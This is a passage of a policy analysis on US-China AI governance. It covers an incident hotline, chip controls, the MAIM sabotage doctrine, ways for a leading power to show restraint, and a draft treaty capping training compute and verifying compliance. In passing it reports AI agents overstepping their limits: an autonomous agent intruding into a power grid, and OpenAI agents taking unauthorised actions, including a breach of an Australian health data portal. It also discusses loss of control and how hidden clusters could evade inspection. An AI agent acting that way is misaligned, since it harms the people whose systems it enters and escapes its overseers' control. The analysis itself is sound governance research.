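The experts disagree about whether the agent in the power grid should trigger a call. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would include this one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that the governments would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The agent has done no harm yet, so by his test neither government would need to call until it caused something like a blackout. The American proposal of September concerns threats to national security, which might include an intrusion into the grid but not one into a shop.

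The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident. A stolen model is awkward to report because the country reporting the theft may suspect the country it is calling. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government can report an accident, or warn that criminals are misusing one of its companies' models, but it won't report an attack it ordered.

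A threshold as low as Triolo's could produce many calls. OpenAI alone told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents this year. Staff who receive warnings every few days may stop reading them carefully. But a threshold as high as Chan's would leave the line unused until a disaster. The people at each end would never have spoken before, and the call would come too late to be convincing.

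A channel with two levels would solve much of this. Technical staff could exchange routine notices about intrusions, and only the gravest cases would go higher. Sisson similarly suggests that incidents affecting nuclear command or equally critical systems should quickly reach both leaders.

### Lines that worked and lines that rang

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The Washington-Moscow line opened in August 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, during which the Americans had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The two governments chose a teleprinter over a telephone because a hurried spoken remark is easy to mistranslate, and operators tested the line every hour.

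The line proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War, when Israeli forces attacked the American spy ship *Liberty* in what Israel said was a mistake. American aircraft took off from a carrier to help, and President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why. Soviet officers could detect the planes but not their purpose. Chinese engineers watching the agent in the grid would similarly be unable to tell its purpose.

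The American and Chinese militaries have had a telephone link since 2008, but it has been unreliable. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, the senior White House official for Asia, complained that lines to China rang for hours in an empty room. In August 2022 China broke off several military contacts in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. China agreed to restore the suspended contacts only when Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

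The equipment worked in these cases, but China chose not to talk. Americans tend to think a hotline is most useful when relations are worst, while China has withdrawn contact when angry. Some analysts add that Chinese leaders suspect that crisis lines make American forces bolder near China's coast.

That suspicion applies less to AI. A Chinese company could also lose control of an agent, and Beijing would then want Washington to answer. But United Daily News reports that the governments are preparing the dialogue within their trade consultations, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If a quarrel over tariffs ended those consultations, the AI talks might stop too. A permanent technical staff that exchanged test messages every day would be harder to disband quietly. In *Before the first AI crisis*, an article from the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and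 Murphy (2026) write that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking".

### Chips and the American lead

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese customers had been renting in data centres abroad. Global Times reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new limits among the threats to the improvement in relations.

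The best Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own supply, and that China was probably many years behind. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted China to get only older chips and would accept selling it none, but he acknowledged that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves".

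These controls already slow China's AI, but China did not agree to them and gets nothing in return, so they don't build trust. They may also give Beijing a reason to see American talk of safety as another way to hold it back, though China might have less reason to negotiate if it could buy the chips freely. The controls would help mutual restraint most if Washington were willing to relax some of them in exchange for limits that inspectors could check, but the administration has not proposed this.

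The American lead makes talks easier but agreements harder. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in being ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve the discussions. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump put the lead at a year or more, longer than Finke's estimate of seven months. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, points out that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. A country that expects to catch up soon may not want to accept limits that would keep it behind. Trump has also ruled out sharing the American lead, so Stafford and Trager's proposal to trade technology for restraint is not an option.

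### Two governments, two ideas of global rules

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". Two days later, Xi urged the two countries to use their respective strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). After the summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a post quoted by Stan that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

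Trump and Xi differed again in Shenzhen. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" but says of SI, "we have to watch it".

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, and Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit. It would give China a large part in writing the rules and could attract poorer countries that have no say in American rules. The United States is very unlikely to join, since it rejects global governance in general and this body would be based in China.

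The incident channel avoids this dispute because it has only two members and makes no rules, but its membership leaves everyone else out. VOA reports that Australia found an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia would not have learned of the breach through a line between Washington and Beijing. Preventing a war through the channel would be a global public good, but the channel's warnings are a club good, available only to the two governments. They could easily fix part of this by promising to pass on any warning that concerns a third country.

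### Building confidence, or close to the ceiling

McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Chan calls "a grand bargain, or some kind of arms control treaty" very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The underlying reason, according to Sarah Kreps of Cornell University in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), is that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing.

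People who are more hopeful about the talks expect less of them. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the easiest place to start is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Sisson thinks later agreements could build on even a modest one. Even McGuire accepts that dialogue can build confidence, so the talks could be worth having even if he is right about the limits of what they can achieve.

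The dialogue and incident channel could do the most good by making the danger common knowledge between the two governments, which Abraham and colleagues consider necessary for joint caution. A speech about safety is poor evidence that a government takes the danger seriously, because it can easily give one without believing it. A government's report that one of its own companies has lost control of an agent is much better evidence, since it has little reason to invent something so embarrassing. Several such reports in each direction might persuade both governments that they are in a trust dilemma. The reports would not help if one government still believed it could control a superintelligence, and they would not reveal a training run that a country had chosen to hide.

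The exchange of testing practice that Bessent expects would be a bigger step, because it concerns what companies do before anything goes wrong. In an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) similarly wants the two governments' next discussions to cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither side will share many test results, because they would show a rival what a model can do, but the testing methods are less sensitive. If both countries used the same test for whether an agent stays within its instructions, each could at least understand what the other meant by calling a model safe.

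## Deterrence by sabotage or assurance by restraint

No treaty stops the United States or China from trying to build superintelligence first and using it to dominate the other. Strategists have proposed two ways to discourage this without one. Each state could threaten to sabotage any project that would let a rival dominate it. Or the leading state could convince its rivals that it would not use superintelligence to subjugate them, which would give them less reason to race or attack.

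### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for deterrence by sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now heads AI at Meta. They argue that any superpower would disable a rival's AI project rather than let the rival build a system that could overpower it or might escape the rival's control. If every government expects this, in their view, none will try to build such a system. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

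Sabotage could range from covert interference with a training run to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think states would be inclined to sabotage one another's projects anyway, and they want to make this more orderly. Under their proposal, governments would tell one another which projects they considered a threat. They would start with mild measures and move to severe ones only if the project continued. They would also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

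The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stalemate in which each side could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither gained by attacking. The RAND researcher Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses this logic. Neither side attacked during the Cold War because neither could carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first.

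Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that the two work differently. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say it only has to hold for some years, until states can verify one another's restraint. The Iranian case is not encouraging, because the threat of attack did not persuade Iran to give up its programme, so the United States bombed it in 2025. Iran, unlike China, also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

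For MAIM to work, states have to see what their rivals are building and know what would provoke an attack. The attacks also have to succeed without starting a larger war.

### Seeing the project and knowing the threshold

Hendrycks and Khoja think states can see enough of each other's AI development, because the most advanced training needs data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and most AI companies' security is too weak to keep out a well-equipped intelligence service.

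Jason Ross Arnold replies in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and buildings are a poor guide to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a strong model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors. AI development is also spread across many companies and sites, and Arnold expects the United States to find Chinese laboratories harder to infiltrate than China finds American ones.

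A government that knows too little about a rival's AI work may mistake a new cloud-computing service for a bid for superintelligence and attack, or it may miss a real breakthrough. Arnold worries that fear of missing a breakthrough would push governments to attack on weak evidence. Each side would know this about the other and so have a reason to strike first. Each would also have a reason to hide its progress, and neither could easily tell whether the other's spies were looking for signs of danger or stealing research.

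Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence brings these dangers, with or without MAIM. Frightened governments would spy on each other and draw up plans for sabotage anyway. But if sabotage is doctrine, officials prepare it in advance and find it easier to order, so a false alarm is more likely to end in an attack.

Even a government with good intelligence has to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observe that nobody can mistake a nuclear attack, while AI advances in small steps, none of which obviously justifies going to war. Hendrycks and Khoja do name a threshold, "intelligence recursion", by which they mean fully autonomous AI research, with many AI systems developing the next generation.

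That is a sensible place to draw a line, because a state is most likely to pull far ahead or lose control at that point. But companies automate research gradually. A foreign government would struggle to tell a laboratory where AI does 90 percent of the research from one where AI does all of it, because both run much the same chips at full capacity. The government may also have little time to find out. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time at months to years. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says a transition that long would probably give China time to notice and respond, though an unexpected breakthrough could still catch it off guard.

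Hendrycks and Khoja add that a threshold can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the power grid to test the threshold. But Wildeford and Delaney use the same American threat as evidence against MAIM. If the threat deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on data centres, because a Chinese leader might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war.

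### Whether sabotage would work

Mazarr doubts that either country could destroy the other's AI programme, because neither could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the victim could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere or put new facilities underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years, and that protecting everything would slow a racing state down.

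Sabotage is therefore more likely to delay a project than to end it. A six-month delay would nearly close the seven-month gap that Finke estimates between the United States and China, but would do little for a country much further behind. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

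The threat may also fail to deter. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, noticed that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. So it may as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the state building it, stopping is worth 0, and sabotage succeeds with probability *r*. Let *d* be any damage from the attack beyond the loss of the project. Trying is worse than stopping only if

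*rd* > 100(1 − *r*).

If sabotage works 90 percent of the time, *d* must exceed about 11 to deter the attempt. If *d* is 0, even sabotage that works 99 percent of the time would not deter it. Rivals can raise *d* by threatening to damage more than the project, but that also makes a wider war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would help even against a state that refused to stop. The state would have to spend resources protecting its project and might switch to less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it carried on regardless, its rivals would know it was hostile. This is a good argument that sabotage could slow a race, which is a more modest achievement than preventing one.

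Keeping the attacks limited depends on both sides understanding what the attacks mean. Most people now consider it legitimate to train an AI model and outrageous to fire missiles at a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja expect those norms to change, and argue that a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war.

They also say MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, because the risk alone deters rivals. Yet they want early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and the rival can't understand the warning if it doesn't know who sent it. A training run may fail because of a bug, and criminals could be behind even an obvious break-in. Officials who expected sabotage might also mistake an accident for a warning, for example if escaped AI agents broke into a laboratory. A working incident channel would therefore be especially useful.

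### Why a weaker state might choose war now

A state that expects a rival to overpower it may prefer to fight now, even though both would be better off at peace. The rival can promise to treat the other state well, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is dominant. This commitment problem, as political scientists call it, can cause war even when each side knows the other's current strength and aims exactly. German leaders in 1914 were more willing to risk war partly because they expected Russia's army to outgrow theirs within a few years.

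Suppose a war now would do the weaker state 20 units of harm, and subjugation later would do it 100. The weaker state does better to fight if it thinks subjugation is more than 20 percent likely. If it is certain that superintelligence will give the United States a decisive advantage, it will hold off only if it thinks the United States is less than 20 percent likely to use that advantage to subjugate it.

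Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that real governments would be much less certain. Suppose the weaker state sees a 50 percent chance that superintelligence can give anyone such an advantage, and a 60 percent chance that, if it can, the United States will get it. The weaker state then puts the chance of an American advantage at 30 percent, and can hold off as long as it thinks the United States is less than 67 percent likely to abuse that advantage. Modest reassurance might be enough. But as progress in AI removed the uncertainty, the limit would fall back towards 20 percent, so the United States would have to become more convincing as it approached superintelligence.

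### Mazarr's proposal

Mazarr thinks that sudden dominance is unlikely. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to advance faster in some fields than in others. Its discoveries would also take time to test and manufacture. The more likely danger is a growing series of separate harms, such as a terrorist using AI to invent a pathogen, or a model escaping its developers. Neither power could prevent these harms by bombing the other's data centres.

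He therefore proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would avoid using new capabilities in ways that suggested a plan to subjugate others. The United States would also improve its intelligence about foreign AI and keep investing, so that it didn't fall decisively behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, which means protecting data centres and infrastructure, preparing society to cope with disruption, and making sure the country could still retaliate after an attack.

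The United States and China would give up only an option that is already dangerous to use if they promised not to attack, so each might believe the other. Mazarr admits, though, that there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough. Resilience is more expensive but easier to believe in, because a state that protects its hospitals from AI hackers benefits whatever its rival does. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, even considers resilience a competitive advantage, since a country's net gain from AI depends partly on how much it loses to accidents and misuse. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a similar strategy that doesn't try to win the race or slow it down.

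Mazarr's plan therefore requires less restraint than an agreement not to race, because both countries could keep to it while developing AI as fast as they liked. It also conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying visible and vulnerable. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardened its project and refused to negotiate, that would confirm its hostile intentions. If Washington followed Mazarr's plan and Beijing followed MAIM, American precautions against an attack could provoke one.

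The plan also depends on Mazarr's forecast of gradual progress, and he accepts that leaders who expected a sudden shift in power might act violently. IAPS partly supports his optimism by arguing that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, in part because states can disconnect nuclear command systems from outside networks.

### How a leader could show restraint

Patell and Guest consider the harder case, in which the United States gains a decisive advantage, and ask how it could show beforehand that it would not use that advantage to threaten a rival's survival. They focus on the government rather than the companies, partly because rivals may not distinguish between the two. For example, Chinese military researchers treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

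Spending a lot of money to prove good intentions wouldn't work. An aggressive government would spend it too, because it gains even more than a peaceful one if nobody attacks before it is ready. Suppose it values conquest at 100. If it has already spent 60 on looking peaceful, conquest is still worth 100 to it. A penalty of 60 that applies only if it attacks would reduce the gain to 40, so it would still attack, but a penalty of 120 would deter it. The rival wouldn't then need to know which kind of government it faced, since neither would attack.

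A penalty that large is hard to find. A dominant state might not care about its reputation or its trade, and a sum that seems enormous today could be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. Intentions also change, and a trustworthy American president can't bind the next one. The United States has already left several arms control treaties, and Trump's talk of winning the race will not reassure the Chinese government.

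The table sets out the more conventional measures that Patell and Guest consider.

| Measure | Cost to the United States | Why a rival might believe it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks about intentions | Very little | Officials repeat the same aims year after year | Talk is cheap, and dominance could change those aims |
| Rules in AI models against violating other countries' sovereignty | Some loss of military uses | A public process would reveal changes to the rules | Users can get round the rules, and secret models may not have them |
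| Chips that block dangerous capabilities | Years of development and some lost research | A physical limit could outlast a change of president | Permitted research could still lead to new weapons |
| Officials with a record of restraint | A smaller choice of candidates | Their record may be public | They can leave, or change once they have more power |
| More oversight of secret weapons programmes | Less secrecy | More legislators could object | The change itself might suggest that new weapons are coming |
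| Consulting Congress before a first strike | Slower decisions and less freedom for the president | Ignoring Congress could be politically costly | Voters may forgive a successful strike |

Developers would put rules on sovereignty in a model specification, the document that describes how a model should behave. But after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude, a Chinese official would have good reason to doubt that the US government would make its own models refuse an order to attack.

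Requiring the president to consult Congress about an AI-enabled first strike would take a carefully written law. A 2014 bill covered combat operations involving members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week or that the president expected to last that long. Such a strike could be shorter and involve no soldiers. The president could also carry it out as a covert action, which existing law lets him keep from most of Congress. Patell and Guest report that none of the proposed reforms to presidential war powers that they examined became law.

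Patell and Guest also explore three mechanisms that could impose larger penalties or make an attack physically harder. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would put something valuable under another party's control and forfeit it if it attacked a rival. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after an attack. Losing the chips would be expensive, and rivals could see where they were. But the chips might be worth less than conquest, and a United States that was powerful enough might take them back by force before the host could react.

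Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. If the United States had many of them, it would lose much of its ability to strike first. A rival would have to believe that nobody could trigger the weapons by faking an attack, and that the United States had no other weapons it could use instead. A simpler limit, such as a missile that shuts down when it enters a certain country's airspace, would be easier to check, because the missile only has to detect its own location.

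The United States could also install a system that disabled some of its own military data centres if it launched a first strike. The Iran nuclear agreement had a legal version of this, under which UN sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty is more believable than one that someone must choose to impose, but a false alarm or an enemy's trick could trigger the system and cripple the country. The United States could also get around the system by building new data centres without it. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept any of these three mechanisms today, and are not sure that it should.

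### Breakout

Even if rivals fully believed a government's promise not to use superintelligence for conquest, they would still fear that the government could lose control of it. MAIM addresses both dangers, because sabotage stops a project whatever its builder intends. Assurance addresses only deliberate conquest. The resilience Mazarr proposes would help more against smaller accidents than against a system that nobody could stop.

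Deterrence by sabotage also requires some assurance. Patell and Guest, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, argue that a threat deters only if the other side believes it will be left alone when it complies. If the United States expected China to sabotage its data centres even after it had slowed down, it would gain nothing by slowing down.

A breakout is a secret or sudden advance by a party that was supposed to be holding back. MAIM tries to prevent one by making it dangerous. Assurance removes the need for one if a state would race only out of fear, as in a trust dilemma. It does nothing to stop a state that wants to dominate others, and may even help that state by reassuring its rivals.

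A rival therefore has to judge both what a state is building and why. Suppose the United States spreads new data centres across the country to serve customers and withstand attacks. If Chinese officials mistake this for a bid for dominance, following MAIM would lead them to attack a harmless project. If it is a bid for dominance and they believe American assurances, they may do nothing until it is too late.

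## A treaty against building superintelligence

A treaty with inspectors would let a government know more about what its rival is building than sabotage or reassurance would. The most detailed draft so far comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide ban on building it. The treaty would limit the computing power used to train any AI, put most of the world's AI chips under inspection and make some research illegal. The researchers concede that neither government is worried enough to sign.

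### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the ban would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for building it.

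More than 700 people signed at the start, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the total later passed 50,000. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists among the signatories the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. The list also includes Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

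The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign at the launch. Positions some of them took in 2026 suggest why. Amodei asked for a slower pace but not a moratorium. OpenAI has described raising limits on intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Both approaches let companies keep building while they learn what is safe, whereas the signatories want them to learn that before building.

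Both conditions would be hard to apply. Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence was safe before anyone had built it, so their evidence could only come from theory and from weaker systems. "Broad" could mean 60 percent of them or 95 percent. It is also unclear whose public would have to approve, since an uncontrolled system built in one country would endanger all the others. This vagueness does little harm in an open letter and probably helped people with very different politics to sign it, but a government that gives up a technology will want to know who decides when the ban ends.

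### Limits on training

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) is an early draft of a treaty of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is far more detailed, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so the agreement's rules limit compute instead.

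| What the draft covers | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Over 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Over 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any smaller training run | Over 10²² operations | Allowed only with advance approval and monitoring |
| A linked group of AI chips | Over 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent | Allowed only at a declared and monitored site |

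These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times what the draft allows, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, but the lower threshold for further training would stop anyone from improving them much.

A developer whose training run needed approval would hand over its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to agree in writing before the run began. The treaty's technical body could pause the run later if the model behaved worryingly.

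Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Hobbyists are therefore unlikely to break the rules by accident, and anyone cheating with one small cluster would make very slow progress.

### Finding and watching the chips

A cheat with a larger hidden cluster could train a model much faster. About 390 H100s, worth some $12 million at the same prices, could reach 10²⁴ operations in a month. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with 10,000 such chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A cluster able to break the training limit in a month might therefore go undetected. This is tolerable at first, because a model of that size would be roughly as capable as models people already use.

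Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them to declared sites and register them. It would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Officials could trace chips through sales records, electricity use and interviews with people who build data centres. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely.

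New chips would be easier to track. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared site. By default, members could not sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty, which would give them a reason to join. Taiwan, which could not easily sign as a state, might accept inspections through a side agreement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

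Inspectors would also need to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model to answer questions). With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a data centre with slow cables could serve customers but not train new models. This check does well on Coe and Vaynman's test because an inspector can examine a cable without seeing the model. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

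### Who decides, and who punishes

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would keep the registers, run inspections and adjust the technical rules. Its director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Either country could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Read literally, this rule would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own site, much as the Soviet Union could block action under the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the technical body's information and protecting their right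 to use satellites and spies. A refusal would also look suspicious. Still, the rule would be much stronger if neither country could veto an inspection of itself.

If a country broke the rules, the others would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions.

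This resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but adds an agreed threshold and inspections before anyone attacks. A violation of a numerical limit is easier to identify than a vague bid for dominance. But the treaty does not make attacking a nuclear power any safer, because a government that had decided to break its promise not to build superintelligence could also break its promise not to retaliate.

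### Why a fixed limit weakens

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a developer can train a model that would originally have needed *g*ᵗ times as much compute.

| Time after the limit takes effect | Efficiency improves 3 times a year | Efficiency improves 6 times a year |
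|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 6 |
| 2 years | 9 | 36 |
| 3 years | 27 | 216 |
| 5 years | 243 | 7,776 |

Scher and colleagues use an estimate of threefold progress a year. The sixfold rate is an assumption meant to show the effect of faster progress. If the threefold trend has held since DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025, a developer could now match that model with about 5 × 10²³ operations, half of what the treaty would allow.

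To keep the same capability out of reach for three years, the technical body would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ operations to about 3.7 × 10²² at the slower rate, or 4.6 × 10²¹ at the faster one. The lower of these is below the level at which a developer has to report anything. Sixteen H100s, which anyone could keep without declaring them, would reach it in three and a half days, compared with two years for the original limit.

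Miotti and Wasil would have governments review their proposed compute limit at least once a year, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). But if governments kept lowering the limit, the treaty would eventually cover home computers. A single discovery could also make the limit outdated between reviews. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, a gain that would ordinarily take roughly two years.

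The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across many scattered sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Researchers could still improve systems for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, provided the work didn't advance general abilities.

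*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives a speculative estimate that criminal penalties and lost funding would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If effort fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, efficiency would improve by only about 12 percent a year, and a hundredfold gain would take 42 years instead of a little over four. Progress might not slow in proportion to effort, but the example shows how heavily the compute limit depends on the research ban.

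### Checking what researchers do

Research is harder to inspect than training because much of it needs little equipment. Scher cites a study of the innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Under the treaty, nobody would have to declare a cluster twice that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas were useful.

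Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance or make cheating harder. The table gives the main ones. Its judgements of intrusiveness are partly inferred from how each method would work.

| Mechanism | How reliable it might be | How intrusive |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers | Among the best ways to find secret projects, if an insider is willing to talk | Low |
| Spying on likely cheats | Well established, but small research projects leave few physical traces | High for the people watched |
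| Interviews with researchers | Useful for leads, but people can lie and polygraphs are unreliable | Moderate |
| Searches of offices and computers | Could find notes and records, if inspectors know where to look | High |
| Automated review of a company's code | Promising, but inspectors must know that it sees all the code and can't be fooled | Moderate if it reports only violations |
| Permanent auditors inside companies | Better than relying on company records, but no help with secret sites | High |
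| Signed statements from several employees | Weak against a determined cheat | Low |
| Review of methods used in training runs | Can stop secret discoveries from reaching monitored chips | Moderate |
| Scanning what people ask AI models to do | Can find AI doing banned research, but users may disguise the work | High |

Several of these have worked elsewhere. American nuclear regulators have kept resident inspectors at power plants since 1978. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent, because no member has used its right to surprise inspections.

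Whistleblowing works best against large projects. If each person in a secret laboratory independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is 64 percent for a laboratory of 50 people and about 10 percent for a laboratory of five. AI that can do research would let a government cheat with very few people, because it would replace staff who might defect and reveal the project.

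The treaty's most serious practical weakness may be that a hidden data centre could use an existing model to look for better algorithms without training anything. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models didn't seem able to advance AI research much by themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on training. By June 2026, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. Inspectors would then have to control how people used models as well as how they made them, which is harder and more invasive.

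### A halt on demand

Inspections can reveal cheating but can't stop it. Scher and colleagues mention three stronger options that they left out of the draft's main rules. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. Manufacturers could build chips that stopped working unless several countries kept renewing a licence. Or countries could place their AI infrastructure in escrow in a third country, much as Patell and Guest suggest, and lose it if they left the treaty.

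The switch and the licence would each give a country a halt on demand, meaning the power to stop another country's AI chips without its consent. Chips with a switch keep running unless a country decides to use it and can get the signal through, whereas chips with a licence stop unless it is renewed. If both governments had to renew every licence each month, either could shut down the other's chips within a month by refusing to renew, without bombing anything.

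Finke considers it more favourable for signatories to hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, but his proposal doesn't assume that they do. Without the keys, he thinks great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

A country that held such a key could also misuse it. China could threaten to withhold licences during a quarrel over tariffs, or the United States could shut down chips that Chinese hospitals relied on. Anyone who stole the keys could do the same to everybody. Requiring a third party's approval might prevent some of this, but it would also slow a justified halt. The keys could not stop a country from using older chips it had hidden.

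The locks are not ready either. The draft cites an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop locks that could resist a capable government, though less secure versions might be available within months. Until then, the treaty would depend on people visiting data centres.

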